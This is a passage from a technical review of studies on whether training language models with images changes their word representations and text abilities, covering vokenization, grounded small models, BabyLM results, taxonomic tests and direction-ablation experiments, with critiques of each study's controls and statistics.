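This result can be consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that Dream still resembles Qwen2.5. Goel and colleagues measured how much each layer changes the representations, while Kong and colleagues estimated which parts of the network affect particular answers. A network can keep the same overall pattern of change across its layers and still rely on earlier layers for a task such as Countdown.

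Kong and colleagues do not attribute the shift to the loss alone. The conversion also introduced new training data, bidirectional attention, a different way of producing answers and a different course of optimisation. A natural control would be to train Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 on the same additional text with next-token prediction and measure how much their connections change.

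## Small language models trained with pictures

The text experiments change what a network has to predict, but every target still comes from the text. Pictures add information from outside it. They can be used as extra input, which leaves the loss unchanged, or as something to predict, which changes the objective. In small models, these two uses have had quite different effects on what the network learns about words.

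### Predicting pictures as well as words

Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi (2015), in *Learning language through pictures*, trained Imaginet, a pair of recurrent networks that read a caption word by word. Both start from the same word embeddings, the vectors that stand for each word before the network has processed any context. One network predicts the next word at every position. The other waits for the end of the caption and then predicts 4,096 numbers that an existing image classifier computes from the photograph. The total loss is

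$$L = \alpha L_{\text{text}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{image}},$$

so setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the pictures from training, and setting it to 0 removes next-word prediction.

Chrupała and colleagues then checked whether words that people consider related had similar embeddings. On MEN, a set of 3,000 rated word pairs, the correlation with human ratings was 0.53 for the text loss alone, 0.57 for the image loss alone and 0.63 for both together, with $\alpha$ at 0.1. On SimLex-999, a second set of ratings, the correlations were 0.31, 0.32 and 0.39. All three versions trained on the same captions, so the improvement didn't come from extra text. The evidence is thin by current standards, with one score per version and no repeated seeds. MEN also favours training with pictures, because its creators chose words that often appear as image tags.

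The version of the network trained only to predict pictures also learned something about word order, although it never had to predict the next word. It became worse at finding the right photograph when Chrupała and colleagues scrambled the caption.

Imaginet could learn only from captions, which are a small and unusual sample of language. Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Vokenization*, counted about 120 million tokens in the caption datasets of the time, against 3.3 billion in BERT's training text. They also estimated that only about 28% of the tokens in English Wikipedia are words with an obvious visual counterpart. Their method, vokenization, brings pictures to ordinary text by assigning an image, or "voken", to every token. It has four steps:

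1. Tan and Bansal take captioned photographs and compute a vector for each token with a finished BERT and a vector for each photograph with a finished image network. Small added networks shrink both vectors to 64 numbers, so that a relevance score $r(w, x)$ can compare token $w$ with image $x$.
2. They train only the added networks. For each token, the loss is $\max(0,\; 0.5 - r(w,x) + r(w,x'))$, where $x$ is the caption's own photograph and $x'$ is a random other one. The loss reaches zero once the right photograph leads by 0.5.
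3. They run Wikipedia through this matcher and give each token the highest-scoring image from a fixed set of 50,000. Since the token vectors depend on the whole sentence, the same word can receive different images in different places.
4. They train a new language model from scratch on the labelled text. It recovers hidden words as usual, and at every position it also has to pick the token's voken out of the 50,000.

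The new model takes only text as input and uses the vokens as labels, so vokenization changes the training objective but not the input.

After fine-tuning, the models trained with vokens did better on average at both sizes, for both BERT and its later variant RoBERTa. The averages below cover seven language tasks, including MNLI and SWAG. In SWAG, the model chooses a plausible continuation of a described situation.

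| Model | Average, without → with vokens | MNLI | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 6 layers | 75.6 → 76.8 | 77.9 → 78.6 | 56.2 → 58.2 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 79.4 → 82.1 | 79.4 → 82.6 | 65.7 → 70.6 |
| RoBERTa, 6 layers | 70.2 → 72.6 | 73.1 → 76.5 | 55.1 → 60.0 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | 77.6 → 80.6 | 79.0 → 81.0 | 65.2 → 70.4 |

The pictures probably don't account for all of these gains. The matcher uses a pretrained BERT, which had already learned from Wikipedia and a large collection of books. A voken therefore indicates which of 50,000 groups a trained language model would put the word in, and the new model could benefit from that grouping even if the images meant nothing. Tan and Bansal also tried choosing images without BERT, by counting how often a word occurs in each image's captions. The 12-layer model then scored 79.8 on MNLI, barely above the 79.4 it reached without vokens, and it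 lost a point on one of the other three tasks. They attribute the weaker results to the word counts ignoring context, but BERT supplied that context in the original method. Training on 50,000 clusters of BERT's token vectors, without images, would show how much the pictures add.

The voken loss scores every token, so some of the benefit may also come from the number of scored predictions, as with the masked and next-token models of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues.

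### Whole captions, single words or no pictures at all

*Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2023) is the most thorough comparison of ways to train a small language model with pictures. Zhuang and colleagues wanted to know whether pictures make language learning more efficient, since children hear only about a million sentences in their first three years. They trained all their language models from scratch, using six-layer transformers with around 70 million weights. The training sets ranged from 4,300 to 2.1 million image-caption pairs, with 100,000 to 50 million tokens of captions. An image network trained without any text supplied the image features, and its weights stayed fixed.

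The main conditions differed in the loss and in how much of the caption the model received:

- Language-only models learned to predict the next token of the caption, without the picture.
- Image-plus-caption models received both. In the version modelled on a system called GIT, the image features came before the caption and the model still predicted the next token. In the version modelled on CLIP, a contrastive objective matched the whole caption to its picture.
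- Image-plus-word models received each word of the caption separately, as a label for the picture, again with either loss.
- A word-only baseline predicted single words from a start marker, so it could learn nothing except how common each word is.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the models on six benchmarks. For word relatedness, they compared the similarity of two words' representations with human ratings of 2,057 word pairs from the MEN dataset. For semantic features, they trained a linear probe to predict the features people list when describing a word, such as that apples are edible. A probe for lexical relations classified pairs of words as synonyms, opposites, a thing and its category, a part and its whole, or unrelated. Another linear probe predicted a word's usual part of speech.

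The last two benchmarks used whole sentences. One contained 480,000 sentence pairs and tested, for example, whether a model assigned a higher probability to "Wear your shoes" than to "Eat your shoes". The other tested how well a linear regression could predict people's brain responses to a sentence from the model's representation of it.

| Benchmark | Image plus single words, against language-only | Image plus whole caption, against language-only |
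|---|---|---|
| Word relatedness | Better with little data, level or worse at 50 million tokens | GIT version nearly level, CLIP version worse |
| Semantic features | Better with little data, level or worse at 50 million tokens | GIT version nearly level, CLIP version worse |
| Lexical relations | Worse | No clear benefit |
| Part of speech | Worse, and barely above the word-only baseline | No clear benefit |
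| Words in context | Not tested | GIT version about level |
| Brain responses | Not tested | GIT version about level, CLIP version worse |

Pictures helped the models learn what words refer to, mostly when there was little text to learn from. The part-of-speech result is unsurprising, since a photograph labelled "run" shows little about how the word is used in a sentence. The image-plus-word models also captured verb meanings less well than the language-only ones, as measured by SimVerb-3500, a set of rated verb pairs. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that still photographs contain too little information about actions. The models' ratings of colour-word pairs also differed from people's, perhaps because people treat colours as members of one category while the models separate them by appearance.

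Pictures still gave an advantage when the text objective changed. Language-only models trained to predict masked words did well on lexical relations but did worse than the image-plus-word models on relatedness and semantic features.

None of the standard methods for training a model on both sentences and pictures gave the best results. The CLIP version did worse with three-word snippets than with single words, and whole captions did not restore its performance. When trained on snippets, the GIT version beat text-only models trained on the same snippets only when data was scarce. A third design, based on a system called Flamingo, adds layers that use image features to adjust the text representations. It did no better than the language-only models except on parts of speech, where text-only models trained on short snippets also did well.

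Single-word training still carries some information about which words occur together, although Zhuang and colleagues describe it as free of such information. All the words of a caption are matched with the same picture, so "dog" and "leash" would move towards the same image vector even if that vector contained no information about dogs. Consistent with this, the image-plus-word models still learned something useful when the image network had random weights, though less than with a trained one. But a random network also passes on some crude visual information, so this test can't separate the two sources. Replacing every photograph with an arbitrary code would separate them.

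### Does training with pictures give a different kind of representation?

Two models can match human ratings equally well and still differ on individual words. To check for this, Zhuang and colleagues took three models that were trained on all 2.1 million pairs and did about equally well on word relatedness. They correlated the models' scores for the same word pairs with each other, a form of representational similarity analysis, and repeated the calculation for models that differed only in their random seed.

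| Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Language-only, different seeds | 0.96 |
| Image plus single words (CLIP), different seeds | 0.92 |
| Image plus whole caption (GIT), different seeds | 0.96 |
| Language-only and image plus whole caption (GIT) | 0.95 |
| Language-only and image plus single words (CLIP) | 0.70 |

Chance differences between training runs can't explain the 0.70. The image-plus-word model learned a different way of relating words that was about as good by human standards. The GIT model was trained on just as many pictures, yet it related words in almost the same way as a model trained on none.

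The difference probably comes from how training uses the picture. In the GIT version, the image is part of the input, so the model can get a banana's colour from the image whenever the caption mentions it. The representation of the word "banana" doesn't need to store the colour for the loss to fall. The contrastive objective compares the word's representation with the picture, so the representation itself has to contain any visual information that helps identify the picture.

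However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because the model with the correlation of 0.70 also learned from single words instead of sentences, and in batches of 512 instead of 128. Either difference could have changed its judgements, and the lack of sentence context very likely did.

Results for individual word pairs give some idea of how the representations differ. Zhuang and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the model's judgement matched the human one, then looked for word properties that predicted the ranking. Concreteness, a rating of how directly people can experience what a word stands for, was the best predictor for the image-plus-word model but made no difference for the language-only model. This fits the idea that models learn the meanings of concrete words from pictures, but concreteness accounted for only about 2% of the variation between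 pairs.

### Adding a word-level image loss to next-token prediction

The follow-up by Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024), in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling*, combined the two objectives that had worked best separately. Their method, LexiContrastive Grounding, trains one model on whole captions with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + 0.3\, L_{\text{contrastive}}.$$

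The contrastive part works on individual tokens. It rewards the model when a token's representation matches its own picture better than it matches the other pictures in the batch, and when the picture matches that token better than it matches tokens from other captions. Zhuang and colleagues applied it only to the output of the first layer, where a token's representation contains little information about the surrounding sentence. To limit that information, they let each token in that layer draw on only the two tokens before it. The five layers above could then combine words and predict the next one.

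This time, pictures kept helping as the dataset grew. On word relatedness and semantic features, the combined model beat the language-only model and all the earlier image methods at every dataset size, up to 2.1 million pairs. On lexical relations and the sentence test with appropriate and inappropriate contexts, it was slightly ahead when data was scarce.

The likely reason is that the combined model no longer has to give up one source of information for the other. An image-plus-word model gains little from a larger collection of captions because it never learns from their sentences, so language-only models eventually catch up. The combined model learns from the same sentences as the language-only model, and the image loss also trains it to store visual information about each word. Where the image loss applies also seems to matter. Scores were generally lower when Zhuang and colleagues moved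 it to the third layer, replaced it with a contrastive loss on the whole caption, or let first-layer tokens use all the preceding words.

The method also improved prediction of ordinary text. Zhuang and colleagues trained models on captions together with 5 or 15 million tokens of either self-published books or speech to and by children, then tested them on unseen text of the same sort. Perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, was around 5% lower than with language-only training, which corresponds to a drop of about 0.05 in the loss. The models were given no pictures at test time, so they must have stored something useful in their weights. As one would expect, they improved more on concrete words than on abstract ones. On verb pairs, they were no better than language-only models.

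Zhuang and colleagues also rebuilt vokenization with a matcher based on their own small language model, so that no information from an outside BERT could leak into the labels. Models trained with these vokens still did best on lexical relations. When they had to predict the vokens from their first layer, they also reached lower perplexity than language-only models, though not lower than LexiContrastive Grounding. Vokens can therefore be useful without a stronger language model, although they still contain whatever the smaller one had learned.

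A control with shuffled pictures would strengthen the case for LexiContrastive Grounding, because an extra loss can help a small model by discouraging it from memorising its training text, whatever the loss measures. The larger improvement on concrete words is only indirect evidence that the pictures themselves matter.

### How much comes from the captions?

Results from BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on no more words than a child might hear, have been less encouraging. In 2024 and 2025 it included a multimodal track, in which entrants could train models on pictures as well as up to 100 million words. The organisers, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that no entry in the track beat their baseline models. They closed the track for 2026, partly for lack of entries, though competitors may still use pictures in the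 main tracks.

Most entries learned about pictures through captions, and caption words count towards the limit, so training with pictures usually means training on less other text. Captions are a poor substitute for that text, as Tan and Bansal had already found when they trained BERT on captions alone. It scored 69.3 on MNLI and 60.6 on a question-answering task, compared with 73.9 and 77.9 for a model trained on the same number of tokens from Wikipedia.

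In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from the captions separately from the effect of the pictures. Their text-only models trained on 100 million words, mostly from conversation, stories and subtitles. Their multimodal models trained on 50 million words of that text and 50 million words of captions, with one image vector placed before each caption, as in the GIT design. The team used both a standard 12-layer transformer and a looped one, which passes its input through the same 12 layers four times.

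The main test was BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Multimodal training lowered the standard model's score from 75.2% to 71.4% and the looped model's score by almost the same amount. Taken at face value, this means that training with pictures harms the learning of grammar.

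To find out, Hotta and colleagues trained the looped model on the same text, captions and batches, from the same starting weights, and left out only the image vector.

| Training of the looped model | BLiMP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text only | 76.16 |
| Text and captions, with pictures | 72.31 |
| Same text, captions and batches, no pictures | 70.46 |
| Same text and captions in full-length blocks, no pictures | 71.31 |

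The overall loss of 3.86 points combines a drop of 5.71 from the change in text and batching with a gain of 1.85 from the pictures. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 2.73 to 8.68, so the captions and batching clearly hurt performance. The interval for the gain is −1.67 to 5.37, which includes zero.

The wide interval mainly reflects the small number of runs. The gain was positive for each of the three seeds, at 2.23, 0.28 and 3.04 points, with a standard deviation of 1.42. With only three values, the 95% interval is

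$$1.85 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{1.42}{\sqrt{3}} = 1.85 \pm 3.52.$$

With five seeds and the same mean and spread, the whole interval would have been just above zero. The experiment doesn't establish that pictures help with grammar, but it also gives little reason to think they don't.

The size of the gain also depends on how captions are batched for the control. A multimodal model needs each caption in its own sequence, so that the picture can come before it, while text-only training normally joins texts into blocks of equal length. Separate captions make shorter sequences, and the standard multimodal model needed 13,895 weight updates to process its words, compared with 6,827 for the text-only one. When Hotta and colleagues packed the control's captions into blocks, its score rose to 71.31, which would reduce the apparent gain from pictures to a single point. Matched batches are a fairer comparison,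 but even then, removing the image vector also removes a position from the sequence. Hotta and colleagues tried keeping the position and filling it with zeros, but all three training runs failed.

Some of the damage came from changes other than adding captions. The plain text used to train the multimodal models was the first 50 million words of the text collection, which happened to contain no film subtitles or encyclopedia articles and to have twice the usual share of conversation with children. The order of captions and plain text also mattered. A looped model that moved gradually from captions to plain text scored 72.7%, about the same as one that mixed them evenly throughout, while a model that moved from plain text to captions scored 66.6%.

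The models still learned to use pictures when describing them, much like the GIT models of Zhuang and colleagues, whose judgements about words hardly changed. Swapping in the wrong image raised the average loss per caption token by about 1.5 and increased the loss for at least 98.6% of captions. These captions came from the training data, so part of the effect may be memory of particular image-caption pairs. The models also answered questions about images 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points more accurately with the right picture than with a wrong one.

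The language-only models in the two Zhuang studies also learned from the captions, so the caption problem doesn't affect those studies' main results in the same way. It does matter for claims that a multimodal model is better or worse than a model trained on ordinary text, because a loss from the captions can easily hide a gain from the pictures.

### Pictures without captions

A text-only model can also start from embeddings that contain visual information, without using captions. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) averaged the features that an image network computed for each word's labelled image regions, and used the average as the word's starting embedding. Words without a labelled region started with random embeddings. A masked language model then trained on about 10 million words of text. The loss, text and architecture were the same as in the baseline, so only some of the starting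 weights differed.

The effect remained after ten passes over the training text. Accuracy on COMPS, a test of what properties objects have, rose in all nine combinations of three image networks and three vocabulary sizes, by an average of 1.3 points. BLiMP scores did not change consistently. Bylinina repeated the training for one of the combinations with three random seeds, and COMPS accuracy rose by 1.46, 1.05 and 0.77 points.

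The same combination gained between 2.2 and 2.9 points on a purpose-built test, in which the model should prefer "A cucumber is green" to "A dune is green". In July, it scored 39.6 points on the 2026 BabyLM leaderboard, compared with 37.9 for its text-only baseline and 38.7 for the strongest official baseline listed. Pictures can therefore help a small model beat that official baseline when they don't use any of the word budget.

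It is less clear that each word benefits from its own pictures. Words with image-based embeddings tend to be common words, and common words improved most. After Bylinina adjusted for frequency, word pairs with image-based embeddings gained 1.2 points and pairs without them gained 1.0. Many words in the second group share word pieces with words in the first, which could give them some of the visual information. The embeddings may also just give training a better-organised starting point, in which case vectors assigned to the wrong words might help almost as much.

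## Adding vision to a language model that is already trained

Developers of large models usually take a finished language model, connect an image network to it and carry on training. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, describe how this works in Qwen2.5-VL, which grew out of the text-only Qwen2.5:

1. A vision encoder, here a vision transformer, turns the image into a set of vectors for its patches.
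2. A small network called the merger converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for word pieces.
3. The language model receives the converted vectors in its context, next to the embeddings of the words, and predicts the text that follows.

The developers train the encoder with a contrastive objective, then train all three parts together on questions about images, and finally adapt the model to long inputs such as videos. The language loss is still next-token prediction, with an image in the context, much as in the GIT models of Zhuang and colleagues.

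Some developers freeze the language model during this training, so a prompt without a picture passes through the same language weights as before. Visual training can change text-only behaviour only if it changes those weights or adds layers that also process plain text.

### What a before-and-after comparison isolates

A language model and its visually trained descendant share their original training text, most of their architecture and a common set of starting weights, which removes many of the usual differences between public models. What remains is everything the developers did next. Besides pictures, the added training brings new captions, questions and answers, many more weight updates and sometimes instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. For any text score,

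$$\text{after} - \text{before} = \text{effect of the added text and updates} + \text{effect of the pictures},$$

and the comparison reveals only the sum. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to repeat the added training without the pictures. Hotta and colleagues did this with their small models, and the two effects pointed in opposite directions.

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven such pairs in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. Their list of models shows how much can change besides the addition of images to training.

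| Text-only model | Visually trained descendant | Other recorded differences |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7B | LLaVA-1.5 | None |
| Mistral-v0.2-Instruct, 7B | LLaVA-Next | None |
| Qwen2-Instruct, 7B | LLaVA-OneVision | Video in training |
| Qwen2, 7B | Molmo-D | Instruction tuning |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | Video in training |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | Llama-3.2-Vision, 11B | 3 billion more parameters |
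| Llama-3.1-Instruct, 8B | Llama-3.2-Vision-Instruct, 11B | 3 billion more parameters |

If Molmo answers questions better than Qwen2, instruction tuning could fully explain the difference. Even in the pairs with no other recorded difference, the vision model was trained on new text as well as pictures. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that causal evidence would require closer access to the training data and objective, which is difficult because the models are large and few developers release their data.

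### Text skills gained and lost

Earlier before-and-after comparisons mostly used general language tests, and Qin and colleagues describe the results as mixed. FLAVA, a model trained on images and text, scored about 8 points higher than its base masked language model on tasks like those in GLUE, but only after fine-tuning on the tasks. Molmo scored below its text-only ancestor on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. Qin and colleagues find more evidence that visual training harms text performance than that it helps, and note that such losses have been used to argue for freezing the language model. The losses may come from the added text rather than the pictures, as they did in Hotta and colleagues' experiment.

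Two narrower comparisons found no substantial differences between models trained with and without vision. One covered grammatical categories, and the other covered tasks that seem to need knowledge of the physical world. Qin and colleagues therefore looked at the arrangement of concepts into broader and narrower categories, where pictures seem more likely to help.

### How the category questions were built

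Qin and colleagues' test, TaxonomiGQA, adapts GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. Each photograph in GQA comes with a list of its objects, their attributes and their relations. They used templates to turn this list into a written description, so that a text-only model could answer the questions. They then wrote new versions of each question, replacing the object with each broader category above it in WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words. For example, a question about dogs led to separate questions about canines, mammals, vertebrates and animals.

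For each of these questions, they wrote four decoy questions about things that were absent from the scene and outside the object's chain of categories. If a description mentions a dog on a surfboard, the answer to "are there any mammals?" is yes and the answer to "are there any fruits?" is no. They left out scenes with repeated or very many objects, and kept only questions with yes-or-no answers. The test covers 276 pairs of a narrower and a broader category, and contains 1,342 scenes and 29,604 questions, or 148,020 with the decoys.

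A model scores a point only if it answers a question and all four of its decoys correctly, so random guessing would succeed once in 32 times. Qin and colleagues calculated three scores. Overall accuracy counts all the questions. Conditional accuracy counts the questions with broader categories, but only where the model had already answered the original question correctly. Hierarchical consistency is the strictest:

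$$\mathrm{HC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(X_i)\prod_{j=1}^{k_i} c(X_{ij}),$$

where $c$ is 1 for a point and 0 otherwise, $X_i$ is an original question and $X_{i1}, \dots, X_{ik_i}$ are its versions with broader categories. One mistake anywhere in the chain reduces the product to zero.

The visually trained model did better than the text-only model it was built from in six of the seven pairs, all except LLaVA-1.5, although the test included no pictures. The advantage was clearest for Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo.

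Three of the descendants had trained on GQA itself, so Qin and colleagues checked whether models could be repeating remembered answers. The visually trained models answered 89% to 99% of the original questions correctly with the description, but only 49% to 60% without it, where guessing gives 50%. Memory of particular answers therefore can't explain much. Practice with this style of question still could, but the two models with the clearest advantage, Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, had not trained on GQA, according to Qin and colleagues' list.

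Visual training could also have raised scores by correcting a tendency to answer "yes" too often, without changing how the model handles categories. A text-only model with that tendency would lose points on the decoys. In six of the test's 13 question types, which make up 40% of the test, "no" is the right answer to the original question and to every decoy. A model that always answered "no" would therefore get 40% for overall accuracy and 100% for conditional accuracy. The visually trained models clearly didn't do this, because they answered too many of the original questions correctly.

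### Having category knowledge and using it

Qin and colleagues tested two explanations for the improvement. Visual training might have changed what the models know about which things belong to which categories, or it might have left that knowledge much the same and made the models better at applying it to a task. A model can answer "yes" when asked whether a dog is a mammal and still fail to find a mammal in a description that mentions only a dog. Earlier work had found that language models learn category relations but often fail to apply them.

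To test the knowledge alone, Qin and colleagues asked questions of the form "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" for all 276 pairs, again with four decoys each. Apart from the Llama-3.1 pair without instruction tuning, most models scored highly and about as well as their partners. High scores leave little room for visual training to raise them, so the test is better at detecting lost knowledge than added knowledge.

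Qin and colleagues also compared the models' stored vectors for words. A language model has an output vector for each word piece, which it compares with its final activations to calculate the probability of that piece coming next. They transformed these vectors with a method by Park and colleagues, so that the similarities between vectors reflect how concepts are nested, and then compared the two models in each pair by representational similarity analysis. The correlation was 0.95 for the Qwen2.5 pair, 0.96 for Qwen2 and Molmo, and 0.99 for the other five pairs. Each model's similarities also correlated with distances in WordNet, at between 0.38 and 0.43, and visual training changed this correlation by at most 0.01. They also checked the input embeddings and found no case in which visual training moved words closer to their broader categories.

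Two networks that share their starting weights would be expected to have very similar word vectors. These vectors are also at the input and output ends of the network, so knowledge could have changed in the layers between them while the vectors barely changed. The direct questions test the whole network, so they are better evidence that little of this knowledge changed.

For the second explanation, Qin and colleagues examined the representations of words and questions in context, using only the Qwen2.5 pair. They used only questions whose correct answer was "no" for both the broader category and the decoys, so that different answers couldn't cause differences in the representations. For each question, they measured how similar the representation of "dog" in the description was to that of "mammal" in the question, and subtracted its similarity to the closest decoy. Correct answers were more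 likely when this gap was larger, at most layers in both models, and the association was often stronger in the visually trained model. It was much weaker when they used the average decoy instead of the closest.

They then reduced each model's final representation of the whole question to the two directions along which these representations varied most. A straight line separated questions about a correct broader category from questions about decoys with substantially fewer errors in the visually trained model than in the text-only model. The analysis included only questions that the model could answer in their original form, so the two sets differed somewhat, with 37,790 examples from the text-only model and 40,145 from the visually trained one.

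These results fit the idea of better deployment, but they are correlations from one pair. Removing the directions that separate the two kinds of question would test whether Qwen2.5-VL depends on them. The added training also included a lot of practice in matching words in a question to objects in a scene. That practice could well improve deployment even if written descriptions replaced all the photographs.

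Qin and colleagues looked for a more specific contribution from vision by testing whether the model did better on categories whose members look alike. Equines, for example, look more alike than animals in general do. Visual similarity, measured with a separate set of photographs, predicted the conditional accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL with a slope of 0.52 (standard error 0.19). For the text-only model the slope was 0.23 (standard error 0.17), which is not statistically significant. These results aren't good evidence of a difference between the models, because the gap of 0.29 would have a standard error of about 0.25 if the two estimates were independent. Categories whose members look alike are also often narrow, and narrow categories could be easier for a model for reasons unrelated to appearance.

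### Removing a vision-language direction

Qin and colleagues didn't intervene on their models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, did, in ten models that handle both text and images. They looked for a direction that separates the two kinds of input. With $\mu_{\text{text}}$ and $\mu_{\text{visual}}$ for the average vectors of words and of image pieces, the direction is

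$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}} \rVert}.$$

They then gave the models plain-text problems and used projection ablation at chosen layers to remove the direction, entirely in some models and partly in others.

The first set contains problems that a reader might solve by picturing a scene. In the navigation task, for example, the model reads a list of movements and must decide whether they lead back to the start. The second set contains problems with formal rules, such as working out whether a logical expression is true. If removing the direction harms performance only on the first set, the model needs something along that direction to solve those problems.

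The effect was most striking in Chameleon-7B, where removing the direction at one early layer lowered the navigation score by 27.6 percentage points and raised the score on logical expressions by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. A stricter control used 20 random directions scaled to remove as much of each activation vector as the real one did. Removing the real direction hurt navigation by 15.2 points more than logic, while the random ones produced an average gap of −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The particular direction clearly matters in Chameleon, but the size of the gap is unstable. Removing the same direction from the same eight layers produced gaps of 32.0, 20.0 and 15.2 points in different runs.

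It is less clear that the model lost an ability to navigate. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had lost track of the route but kept answering yes or no should score about 50%. Chameleon scored 42.0% before the intervention and 14.4% after it, so many of its replies probably no longer contained a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues say that changes on these tasks partly reflect shifts in the answers Chameleon gives. Its score on another logic task rose by 24.7 points, which they link to the large number of questions it had left unanswered before the intervention.

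To find out whether visual training had created this dependence, Zhang and colleagues removed the same directions from text-only models.

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Change on the spatial task | Change on the logic task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, eight early layers | Chameleon-7B | −27.2 | +4.8 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-7B (text only) | Chameleon-7B | −2.0 | Within 3.3 of zero | Not given |
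| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | −28.7 | +1.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (text only) | Qwen3-VL-8B | Not given | Not given | About 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (text only) | Qwen2.5-VL | Not given | Not given | 18.5 |

Removing Chameleon's spatial direction from LLaMA-7B had no more effect than removing random directions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training introduced the effect in Chameleon. But Chameleon was trained on text and images together from the start, so it has a similar design to LLaMA-7B but was not built from it. Networks with separate starting weights can hold the same information along quite different directions. A direction from Chameleon would then be almost arbitrary in LLaMA, and removing it should do little even if LLaMA had an equally important spatial direction of its own. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether visual training introduced the dependence.

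The Qwen comparisons are more informative because the visually trained models inherited their weights, and with them the meaning of many directions, from text-only ones. Qwen2.5-7B has documented text-only pretraining, yet removing a direction taken from Qwen2.5-VL harmed its spatial reasoning more than its logic, so at least part of the structure existed before visual training. Zhang and colleagues argue that visual training amplified and purified this structure. The Qwen3 pair supports purification better than amplification. The visually trained model's gap is no larger than its ancestor's, but removing the direction spared its logic task, whereas in the ancestor it damaged all tasks by about 5 points. This comparison is weaker because Qwen3's developers have not fully disclosed its training data.

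### How far the spatial effect extends

The best evidence that the direction matters for reasoning comes from the visually trained Qwen3 models. On multiple-choice questions about what someone would see from another position, where guessing scores 25%, the intervention lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 59.3% to 27.3% on an easy set and from 68.7% to 26.0% on a hard one. Using five random directions instead changed the scores by no more than 4 points. Unlike Chameleon, this model could do the task before the intervention, and it still gave well-formed answers to almost every question afterwards.

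Removing the direction also impairs tasks that aren't spatial. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to keep track of objects that someone repeatedly repaints, its accuracy fell from 100% to 79.3% after three changes of colour, and from 96.0% to 44.0% after twelve. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy at recalling the colours and materials in a written description fell from 100% to 29%. Zhang and colleagues call the structure "vision-shaped" rather than spatial partly for this reason. But since the direction is defined by a difference between words and image pieces, removing it may instead disturb the handling of words more generally, while sparing short logic problems.

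Navigation results were inconsistent in the Qwen models. Qwen3-VL-8B's score hardly changed, so the table above uses questions about coloured objects for that model. In the 32B version, one experiment raised navigation accuracy by 39.3 points and another lowered it from 70.7% to 57.3%.

The method also differed from model to model. For Chameleon-7B, Zhang and colleagues calculated one direction from the model's table of input embeddings. This had no meaningful effect in Emu3, which also represents pictures as tokens, so they calculated a separate direction for each layer from its activations. The layers and the strength of removal varied too. For Chameleon-30B, seven approaches found no selective effect before others succeeded, including one that passed real images through the model's own image tokeniser. Zhang and colleagues give good reasons for many of these choices. Where they chose a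 removal strength by trying a range of values, they also checked it on questions they hadn't used to choose it, and the effects held for Emu3 and Janus-Pro. Still, trying several directions and layers makes it easier to find an effect somewhere, and the sizes of the effects aren't comparable across models. The paper is a preprint without a named venue, although it thanks reviewers and an area chair.

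Two of the models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, can generate images as well as interpret them, and they process images differently for each purpose. In BAGEL, removing a direction based on the image-generation inputs harmed spatial tasks 16.8 points more than logic. For a direction based on the image-understanding inputs, the same difference was −10.9 points, which was not statistically significant. This would fit the pattern in small models, where predicting images affected word representations more than receiving them as input. But removing BAGEL's generation direction also lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 53.6 points. In one set of tests on Janus-Pro, removing either direction harmed navigation by a similar amount, 28.7 points for generation and 24.0 for understanding. Zhang and colleagues say that controlled training experiments are needed to establish whether generating images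 is the cause.

### Shapes described in code

If visual training gave language models a way to picture what they read, it should help most with problems that are hard in words and easy in pictures. Singh and colleagues built such a problem from short programs that draw up to eight rectangles and trapeziums. Each line of code draws one edge, and the lines are shuffled. A model must count the shapes of each kind, using either the finished drawing or the code alone. With only the code, it has to work out which edges belong together and tell right angles from other angles. An answer is marked correct only if both counts are right.

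They compared Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo with their visually trained descendants, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. The descendants did far better when shown the drawing than any model did with the code, but about as well as the text-only models when given only the code. This held whether the models answered immediately, received three worked examples, or could also reason in writing before answering. Written reasoning helped the largest Qwen model count all the shapes, which requires only following edges around closed loops, but did not help it tell the two kinds apart. A third pair, Vicuna and LLaVA, was not a useful test of the idea because LLaVA got only 6% of the answers right even from the drawing.

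Singh and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the number of rectangles or trapeziums from the models' representations of the code. The probes did about equally well on a text-only model and its vision-trained descendant, and better on both than on a network with random weights. A second test used DINOv2, an image network trained without text, and measured how well a linear map could match each program to DINOv2's representation of the corresponding drawing, out of 256 candidates. Visual training again brought no clear improvement, and the result was the same for photographs with ordinary captions. These findings are consistent with the models' answers. Learning to answer questions about images had not noticeably increased the visual information in the models' representations of text.

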